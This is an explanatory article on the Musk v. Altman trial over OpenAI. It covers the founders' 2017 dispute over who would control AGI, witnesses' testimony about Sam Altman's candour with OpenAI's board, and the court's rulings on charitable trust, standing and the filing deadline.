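# Who should control powerful AI: the public and legal debate over one person's hands

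## The judge's remark and the dispute behind it

*Musk v. Altman* is a civil lawsuit over the future of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and supplied most of its early money, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. The case was tried in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that on 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

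The trial between the two men drew wide attention because it touched on who should control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Control here means the power to decide how to build, release, change or stop a system, including the power to remove whoever makes those decisions. On 30 April 2026, the third day of Musk's testimony, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers that she suspected plenty of people would not want humanity's future in Musk's hands. She added that her court would not go into the matter.

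### The exchange of 30 April 2026

The exchange began when OpenAI objected to a slide, prepared by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Musk's side planned to call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness on AI. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, Russell had written a report on AI safety before the trial, and OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude his testimony as unreliable. In an earlier ruling, she refused most of that request but barred Russell from giving an opinion on how likely a catastrophe or human extinction was. Molo took the ruling to mean that Russell could not put a number on the risk but could still tell the jury that it existed. The judge disagreed and kept the whole subject out.

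NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed Molo's protest. He called it "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury and said that everyone could die because of AI. The judge replied that she believed he might believe that, and he said many experts held the same opinion. She then said it was ironic that his client, Musk, was working in "the exact space" despite these risks, and that she suspected there were "plenty of people who don't want to put the future of humanity" in Musk's hands. "But it doesn't matter," she added, because the court would not get into those issues. She granted that AI carried risks and that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but this trial concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust.

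News outlets printed the remark in several forms. Jaano Junction's *People do not want future of humanity in Musk's hands* has "a number of people" in the text but no quantity in the headline. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* and The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* both have "some people", and neither includes "I suspect". The Associated Press's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) also gives no quantity, quoting the judge as saying that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". These small differences change the claim, because few would dispute that some people distrust Musk, whereas the AP's wording reads as a statement about the public at large.

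A transcript should settle the judge's wording, and one should exist, since The Ringer (2026) described a court stenographer at the same trial asking Altman to repeat a phrase for her record. But the outlets did not quote from a transcript, and listeners outside the courtroom could not have checked the words. According to the notice *Musk v. Altman trial* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the court began its live audio on 4 May, four days after the remark, and prohibited recording. NTD's version is the best one to use, except for one word that is probably wrong. It quotes the judge as saying that Musk was "eviscerating" a company in the field, while the AP and TechRadar both have "creating" and Local News Matters has "developing the same technology". NTD also got the judge's surname wrong in its opening line, so it probably misheard or mistyped this word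 too.

The jury did not hear this exchange. NTD reported that it took place before court began that day, while Local News Matters and the AP's reporters, in ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), reported that it took place before the jurors came in. The judge's remark was an aside to lawyers during an argument about the scope of expert testimony. She made no finding about Musk's fitness to run an AI company and offered no survey or other support for her guess about public opinion.

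The jurors did hear something close to her point about irony, though, when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk. Musk confirmed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and his AI company, xAI, were all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not released its latest models as open source. CTV News described him as struggling to explain how his own for-profit AI business differed from the one he was suing. The ruling also did not keep the subject of control from the jury. Russell testified the following week about a "winner take all" struggle over AI, which he considered a danger to humanity in itself, and said that the first company to reach human-level AI would have a very big and growing advantage.

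### OpenAI from 2015 to the trial

Musk, Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no shareholders to pay and must spend the money on its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions differ. The AP described it as technology that surpasses humans "at many tasks", NTD added that it could operate autonomously, and Musk told the jury that it meant AI "as smart as any human". "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, regardless of how they compare with people.

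Control was a concern from the start. Musk testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which he said had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and a co-founder, Larry Page, who did not worry enough about the dangers. Both Musk and Altman have said they meant to keep AGI from coming under any one person's control, but each camp now says the other man wanted that control.

The amount Musk gave is disputed. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reported about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, and Musk used the $38 million figure on the stand. Other accounts give $44 million for 2016 to 2020. The longer period may explain part of the gap, and so may the form of the gifts, since Musk paid the rent on OpenAI's offices as well as making quarterly donations. Mekelburg and Poritz (2026), in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial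 Commitment to OpenAI*, described how Savitt pressed him on the amount.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, after a quarrel with the other founders over who would be in charge. He said he was leaving because of a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit, and outside investors could now earn returns up to a cap. Altman defended the change by saying that no other structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk testified that capped returns were compatible with a charitable mission unless the cap was so high that it hardly limited them.

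Microsoft became OpenAI's most important outside backer, and in September 2020 OpenAI gave it an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He testified that Altman later reassured him.

Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and has since merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then brought the federal case that August and added Microsoft as a defendant in November. In February 2025, he and a group of for-profit investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets. Savitt questioned Musk about the offer at trial to suggest that he, too, would have run those assets as a business.

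OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit took 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft took 27 percent. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, described the two claims that went to trial. One was unjust enrichment, meaning a gain that it would be unfair to let the defendants keep. The other was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that its holder has a legally enforceable duty to use for a charitable purpose, and Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had taken such property and built a private business with it. He asked the court to award $134 billion in damages to OpenAI's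 nonprofit, return OpenAI to a nonprofit structure, and remove Altman from the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing to slow down a rival of xAI.

The founding documents offer some support to each side. Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters report, notes that the word "charity" does not appear in the blog post that announced OpenAI in 2015. This is awkward for Musk, who used the word often, though an organisation can take on charitable duties without using it. Musk also conceded that he had no contract setting terms for his donations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), he told the court that he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter: "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit."

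### Three questions about control

Arguments about the case tend to confuse three questions: who controls an AI system now, who should control it, and who has the legal right to object. The first is a question of fact, and the evidence includes board seats, voting shares, contracts, and what happens when the people involved fall out. The second requires judgment about power, competence and trust. The third depends on matters such as trust law and filing deadlines, so a person may be right about who should be in charge and still have no claim that a court will hear.

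On 30 April the discussion moved within a few sentences from how dangerous AI might be to who should control it. Molo wanted the jury to hear about the danger because it makes it matter more who controls AI, and the judge's reply about Musk was also about who ought to have control. Her ruling had to answer different questions, namely whether OpenAI's leaders had broken duties that came with charitable property and whether Musk was entitled to complain about it.

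Her point about irony is fair against Musk as a spokesman for safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he argued on the stand that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, yet he owns a for-profit AI company. OpenAI's lawyers also said he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. If all of that is true, it gives people a reason to doubt that Musk should have the technology, and it may help explain why he sued. It does not show that OpenAI followed its charitable purpose, because a donor with selfish motives can still be right that a charity has misused his gift.

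The protesters outside the courthouse opposed both Musk and Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described their signs as casting ordinary people as the losers in an industry controlled by out-of-touch billionaires. One critic of the industry told the paper that "this hugely important technology" was in the hands of for-profit corporations run by people like Musk and Altman. No verdict could have met that objection. If Musk had won everything he asked for, OpenAI would have gone back to being a nonprofit with Altman off its board, but xAI would have stayed under Musk. The finding that Musk sued too late also left open whether Altman had behaved well.

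### The kinds of evidence

Different questions call for different evidence. The founders' emails and sworn testimony are the closest thing to a record of what each of them wanted when they still worked together. Much of this evidence is public because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to release each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. But the lawyers also chose which evidence to submit, and the witnesses had a large financial stake in how they remembered events. Court rulings are more authoritative but much narrower, since they settle who may sue, over what and by when.

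Company charters and shareholdings show who formally controls an AI company, but the person with formal power does not always manage to use it, so how boards and chief executives have behaved in a crisis also matters. Market data show how many companies can build frontier AI and who supplies them with money and computing power, but not how many companies would be enough. Statutes and government contracts set out what a state can demand of a developer and what the developer may refuse. Whether one person, a few companies or a wider public should have control is mostly a matter for argument, and the arguments rest on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how far anyone can trust the people who run it. The judge's guess about what people want is easier to check because pollsters have asked the public similar questions, though the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

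## What the founders' emails and testimony show about one person's control

In the summer and autumn of 2017, four of OpenAI's founders, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, tried to agree on a for-profit company that could raise the money they thought AGI would need. The talks failed over how much of the company Musk would control. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails from those weeks in reply to one of Musk's court filings, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines them with others from the court documents. The founders testified about these events in 2026. The emails deserve more weight than the testimony because the founders wrote them to reach a deal, years before the lawsuit, though part of the negotiation took place on calls and in meetings.

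### The terms Musk asked for

Musk doubted the nonprofit form before OpenAI opened, writing to Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. Cost made the question pressing in 2017. That July Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost something under $10 billion, far more than donors were giving. Brockman noted after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step.

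The founders soon had to consider how long one person could be in charge. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever had told her. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power would spread out after two or three years. They were more flexible about the years before that. Zilis thought they would let Musk have nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and a wider group could overrule him in extreme cases. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

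The talks continued anyway. One of the negotiators described Musk in a text message of 4 September as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50 to 60 percent of the shares. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. Either way, it is a secondhand report of what Musk wanted, so his own email of 13 September is better evidence. In it, he asked for the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

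According to OpenAI, Musk also said he would need to be chief executive. ABC News reported Brockman's testimony that Musk had at first seemed open to Altman taking the job but then said people needed to know that he himself was in charge. Brockman and Sutskever described the same remark in a September 2017 email, so Brockman's recollection is more credible than most of those the jurors heard.

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the proposed new company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk opposed any for-profit OpenAI, and at trial he did not quite claim that. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reported him saying that there was nothing wrong with a for-profit organisation, but "you just can't steal a charity". His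 lawyers had gone further, writing in a filing that he insisted OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the notes of the call from which they took the phrase. In those notes Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to a company philanthropic in character, while keeping the nonprofit in some form.

### How temporary the control would have been

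Musk argued at trial that he wanted control only at the start. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he felt entitled to control, and to the largest shareholding, because he had supplied much of the early funding. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* quotes him as saying that he would have lost control over time because new investors would have diluted his share.

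The email of 13 September partly supports him. PBS reported that he sought four of seven board seats, and Mekelburg and Poritz reported four of twelve. Both figures fit the email, in which he described a board that would start small and grow. His four seats would have been a majority of seven, a third of twelve and a quarter of sixteen, and he called a quarter his minimum comfort level. He added that the founders should probably lose if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against them.

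The same email contained a rule that weakened this promise. Nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven indefinitely, giving him a veto over the expansion that was supposed to end his control. He also wrote that he was very tired and that the terms seemed approximately right, so it may be unfair to read them like a contract, although the other founders wanted one.

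Altman told the jury that Musk had said he wanted control only for the early days but would not sign anything to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman said he doubted the promise because he had worked with many startups, and their leaders rarely gave up power once a company succeeded. Altman was recalling this as a defendant, but his account fits Musk's irritable answer on 28 August, when Zilis passed on a request for such a guarantee.

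Altman also recalled that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but might pass it to his children. OpenAI had given a similar account in January 2026. The story is less well supported than the rest because Sutskever and Brockman did not mention it when they wrote out their objections to Musk's control in September 2017.

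### The email of 20 September 2017

Sutskever raised those objections in an email to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", which he sent on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want that, but had shown in the negotiation how much control mattered to him. For example, he had demanded to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

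Musk had apparently told them that their best protection was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it. They also reminded him that all of them worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when they could build one that prevented it. This is the best argument in the 2017 emails, and it holds even if Musk was a good man, because it depends only on nobody being sure what he would want later.

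The email also criticized Altman. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also credited him with counterbalancing Musk and holding firm on long-term control when they were ready to drop the issue. OpenAI reproduced these passages, but its own commentary quoted only the ones about Musk and introduced them with the words "we told him". A reader could easily assume Altman was one of the writers, but the email was addressed to him and Musk.

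Musk answered nine minutes later. He called the email "the final straw", told the others either to go off on their own or to stay with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Mekelburg and Poritz reported that at trial he said the others had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as many of the shares as possible. The email does not support this, since its writers offered to give up equity and to make themselves easy to fire. But they also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Brockman's stake in OpenAI has since become worth about $30 billion, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

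Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but he did not answer the questions about his motives. *OpenAI Email Archives* also includes a note from Zilis to Musk, dated 22 September, about a conversation with Altman. Zilis wrote that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to decide how much he could work with them.

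### Brockman's diary

After the talks broke down, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, Zilis told them in early October that this meant giving Musk two more seats on the nonprofit's board, promising not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit agreement. They considered the terms but never accepted them. Brockman kept a private diary during these weeks, and Musk's lawyers obtained it through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

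The lawyers quoted the most damaging lines from Brockman's entry of 6 November, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages. Some of the lines look better in context. Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He wrote this after notes on a good meeting with Musk about fundraising, and he was telling himself why the founders should not do it.

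Other lines look no better in context. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also expected that Musk would correctly say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit, just without him. OpenAI answers that nobody lied to Musk, because nobody accepted his terms, and that the founders never hid what they preferred. This answers the charge that they broke a promise better than the charge that they hid a plan. On 22 September, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit. Six weeks later, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they truly wanted "the b-corp", the founders' name for a public benefit corporation.

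The later emails are more favorable to OpenAI. The founders did not remove Musk from the board. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was working on a way to take corporate investment with capped returns, and in March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. In his published reply, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) reports that Musk said he knew of the early discussions but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman's diary is good evidence that he wanted a for-profit without Musk and felt uneasy about it, but much weaker evidence that anyone deceived Musk about the company the founders announced sixteen months later.

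### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

By November 2017 the founders also expected Musk to start a competing AI project inside Tesla. Brockman wrote that the public benefit corporation would have been their first choice, but that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Musk emailed them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI summarised this email as saying that only a merger with Tesla could save it. That overstates what Musk wrote that day, because he also listed a major expansion of OpenAI as a possible way forward.

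Musk went further the next morning, when he forwarded an analysis by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy argued that progress in AI depended mainly on computing power and data, and that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. He thought a new commercial product would take too long and distract from research, so he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving system, and sales of cars and trucks would pay for AI research. Musk agreed and wrote that only Tesla gave OpenAI any hope of matching Google, though he thought even that chance was small.

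OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised a more principled objection in September, when they thought Musk might buy the chip company Cerebras through Tesla. They wrote that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. Folding OpenAI into Tesla would also have put it under a company Musk ran, only months after they had refused him control. But he may have been sincere about OpenAI's need for money. In December 2018, ten months after leaving, he was still telling them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it", and OpenAI later raised money on that scale.

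The parties still disagree about why Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. Delouya and colleagues reported that OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, suggested that Musk had quit because the others blocked him from taking control, while Musk said he wanted to focus on his other companies. Altman thought Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI. All three explanations could be true, and the January email gives some support to each. In it, Musk complained about how others had managed things and refused to stay in a position where people's idea of his influence and time did not match reality.

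### The case against Altman

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the founders had been right not to give control to any one person, "especially Elon Musk", as KTVU quoted one of them. Musk's lawyers replied in effect that control had gone to Altman, and that he could not be trusted. Much of their evidence came from former members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which briefly removed him as chief executive in November 2023.

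Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who was one of those directors, testified by video. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said she voted to remove Altman because of a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes, and complaints from two of his senior managers. She also said she first learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In November 2015 Altman had written to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He probably did not have ChatGPT in mind, but a board cannot judge whether a release needs its consent if it does not know about the release.

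Tasha McCauley, another former director, described the same problem. Local News Matters reported that she joined in 2018 and believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that the structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight. According to Piedmont Exedra, they were also hearing of a "toxic culture" of others copying Altman's dishonesty. They had begun to doubt that they were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm.

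Two senior executives supported the directors. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reported that Sutskever had prepared a 52-page document for the board on what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

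Altman denied being dishonest. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer read out the accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it. The jurors decided the case on timing, so they did not decide which of these witnesses was right.

All four had possible reasons to criticize Altman. Toner and McCauley had to defend their decision to fire him, which was reversed within days. Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he stood to lose money if his testimony hurt the company. He had changed sides in 2023 and called for Altman's return, but he said in court that he did so because he feared the company would otherwise collapse. He did not say that he had been wrong to accuse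 Altman of lying. The four worked with Altman in different roles and made much the same complaint, so a private grudge is unlikely to explain all of it.

Twelve former OpenAI employees made a related case in April 2025, a year before the trial. On their behalf, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, described the brief as accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Their main argument was that taking away the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who cared about safety, some of whom had turned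 down Google or Anthropic, a rival AI company.

One of them, Todor Markov, wrote that departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep equity they had already earned, The Decoder reported. Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, but documents with his signature later appeared. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity". The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal issues before her. Nobody cross-examined Markov on it, though his account of the signed documents is easier to check than his judgment of Altman's character.

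### Wanting control and using it

Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, so colleagues could describe how he used his power and how he treated the people who were supposed to supervise him. Musk never got the control he asked for at OpenAI, so the jurors could only guess from his conduct elsewhere how he would have used it.

Some of that conduct reflects badly on Musk. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), witnesses said he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. Altman said that Musk had demotivated key researchers by ranking their accomplishments. OpenAI also says that in early 2017, while he was one of the nonprofit's leaders, Musk had its researchers spend significant time fixing Tesla's self-driving software. This claim comes from the company he was suing, but if it is true, he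 was already using a charity's staff for his own company, which comes closer to showing how he would have used control than anything in the 2017 negotiations.

Musk's record at xAI is also mixed evidence. Savitt asked whether he had disclosed that he was starting an AI company when he signed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Musk also agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI carries that risk too. He still saw the danger, then, but was willing to accept it in his own company.

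### Stuart Russell on the first company to reach AGI

How much this matters depends on what the control would be worth, and Stuart Russell was the only expert witness who addressed that question. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour. He told the jury that the first company to reach AGI would have a large and growing lead, and that there was a tension between pursuing AGI and safety, AIChief reported. The jurors did not hear his larger fears about AI because the judge had excluded the subject of extinction. PC Gamer found some of those fears in the case documents, including his view that making these systems more capable did not seem sensible.

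Russell's claim about the growing lead is a forecast, and it applies to whichever company comes first, including xAI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that Russell was not there to examine OpenAI's corporate documents or safety policies, so his testimony could not show that the company had broken a founding commitment.

If the first company to reach AGI pulls away from the others, who controls it at that moment matters far more than who controls it in ordinary years, so the length of control in Musk's 2017 offer is important. In July 2017 Sutskever guessed that computers could be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. On that timetable, two or three years of control by Musk would have ended before AGI arrived if he had agreed to a fixed end date, but his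 email of 13 September didn't give one.

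## What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

The court saw emails from the founders' 2017 quarrel over who would control AGI, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers had to decide narrower questions: whether Musk's donations carried binding conditions, whether he had the right to enforce them, and whether he had sued in time. Her written orders of 2025 and early 2026 were fairly favourable to him on the conditions and on his right to sue. He lost on the timing, so neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise.

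### The request for an injunction

Late in 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business until the case ended. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge said at a hearing in February 2025 that she had a high bar for granting one. She refused on 4 March and gave her reasons in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

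A plaintiff who wants such an order normally has to show that he is likely to win at trial, that he is likely to suffer harm that no later payment could repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states accept a weaker showing on the chance of winning if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour. He can then succeed by raising serious questions about the merits, but he still has to show that irreparable harm is likely and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

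Musk's side made four requests. Two relied on competition law and failed for lack of evidence or standing (the right to bring a particular claim). Another relied on a California law against self-dealing by nonprofit directors. Only the attorney general, people the attorney general approves, and the nonprofit's current members, directors and officers can enforce that law, and Musk and Zilis had both left OpenAI.

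The charitable trust request came closest to succeeding. No contract or gift document set out conditions on Musk's money, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought his donations on those terms. But she also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and she called his chance of winning a "toss-up".

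The judge's view of the public interest was more favourable to Musk. She looked at OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which commit it to charitable purposes and state that it is "not organized for the private gain of any person". If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach of it would serve the public, and the balance of hardship would favour Musk because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when tax-deductible donations pay for a nonprofit's conversion into a business. But she thought that Musk's offer of $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets, made a week after the hearing, undermined his claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm.

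Everything the judge said in Musk's favour depended on there being a trust. She treated the other factors as dependent on his likelihood of success, so they could not make up for his weakness on that point, even though a toss-up might seem to be the kind of serious question that the weaker test requires.

Musk's delay in suing played no part in the judge's order, although delay can count against a plaintiff who asks for urgent help and OpenAI had announced a for-profit arm six years earlier. She offered him a quick trial instead, in the autumn of 2025, on the trust claim and perhaps the related contract claims. The trial opened in April 2026.

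Some observers thought Musk had gained more than he lost. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest, who read the order to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, also said the trust question would be the one that mattered at trial. Both were right that the judge was interested in the question, but it was still unresolved when the trial ended.

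### The claims cut in May 2025

Before the judge ruled on the injunction, OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to dismiss Musk's complaint, which contained 26 claims. After that ruling, she set some claims aside for a later phase and considered whether the others could go ahead. At this stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed about half of the claims she considered.

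The judge dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, because a series of emails between 2015 and 2019 did not amount to one. She let Musk argue that the parties had made an implied contract through their conduct. His false advertising claim failed because he had helped write the public statement that he said had misled him, and because by his own account he had agreed to fund the project six months before the statement appeared. Claims he and Zilis brought on OpenAI's behalf failed because they were no longer members. The judge also dismissed the racketeering claims, since developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not crimes the racketeering law covers.

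The court rejected Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped with a fraud, because the false promises he alleged ran from 2015 to early 2019 and Microsoft did nothing that could have helped OpenAI become a for-profit until July 2019. Microsoft still had to answer the claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders break their duties under a charitable trust.

OpenAI again argued that Musk had sued too late. It said Altman had emailed him about the for-profit arm in 2019, so the three-year deadline for a fraud claim had passed in 2022. The judge replied that the email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit whose status was the subject of the alleged promises. She could not decide on the record she had whether the claim was late.

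### The ruling that sent the rest to trial

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, that no charitable trust existed and that he had sued too late (OpenAI, 2025). A judge can grant this only if no important fact is in real dispute, and must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

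The longest part of the ruling concerns standing. California once allowed only its attorney general to enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. Legal scholarship has shifted on whether this group includes the settlor, the person who gave the property. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of trust law by American judges, professors and practising lawyers, excluded settlors in its second edition (1959) but includes them in its third (2012). OpenAI argued that California had never adopted this change, and the judge answered that the state's courts routinely follow the newer edition.

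OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he had not given it the money directly. Most of his gifts passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but can advise the charity where to send it. OpenAI said Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money. The judge disagreed because Musk was suing the recipient over the terms of the gift, not the funds over how they had managed the money. If donors who used such funds lost the right to sue, she wrote, a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

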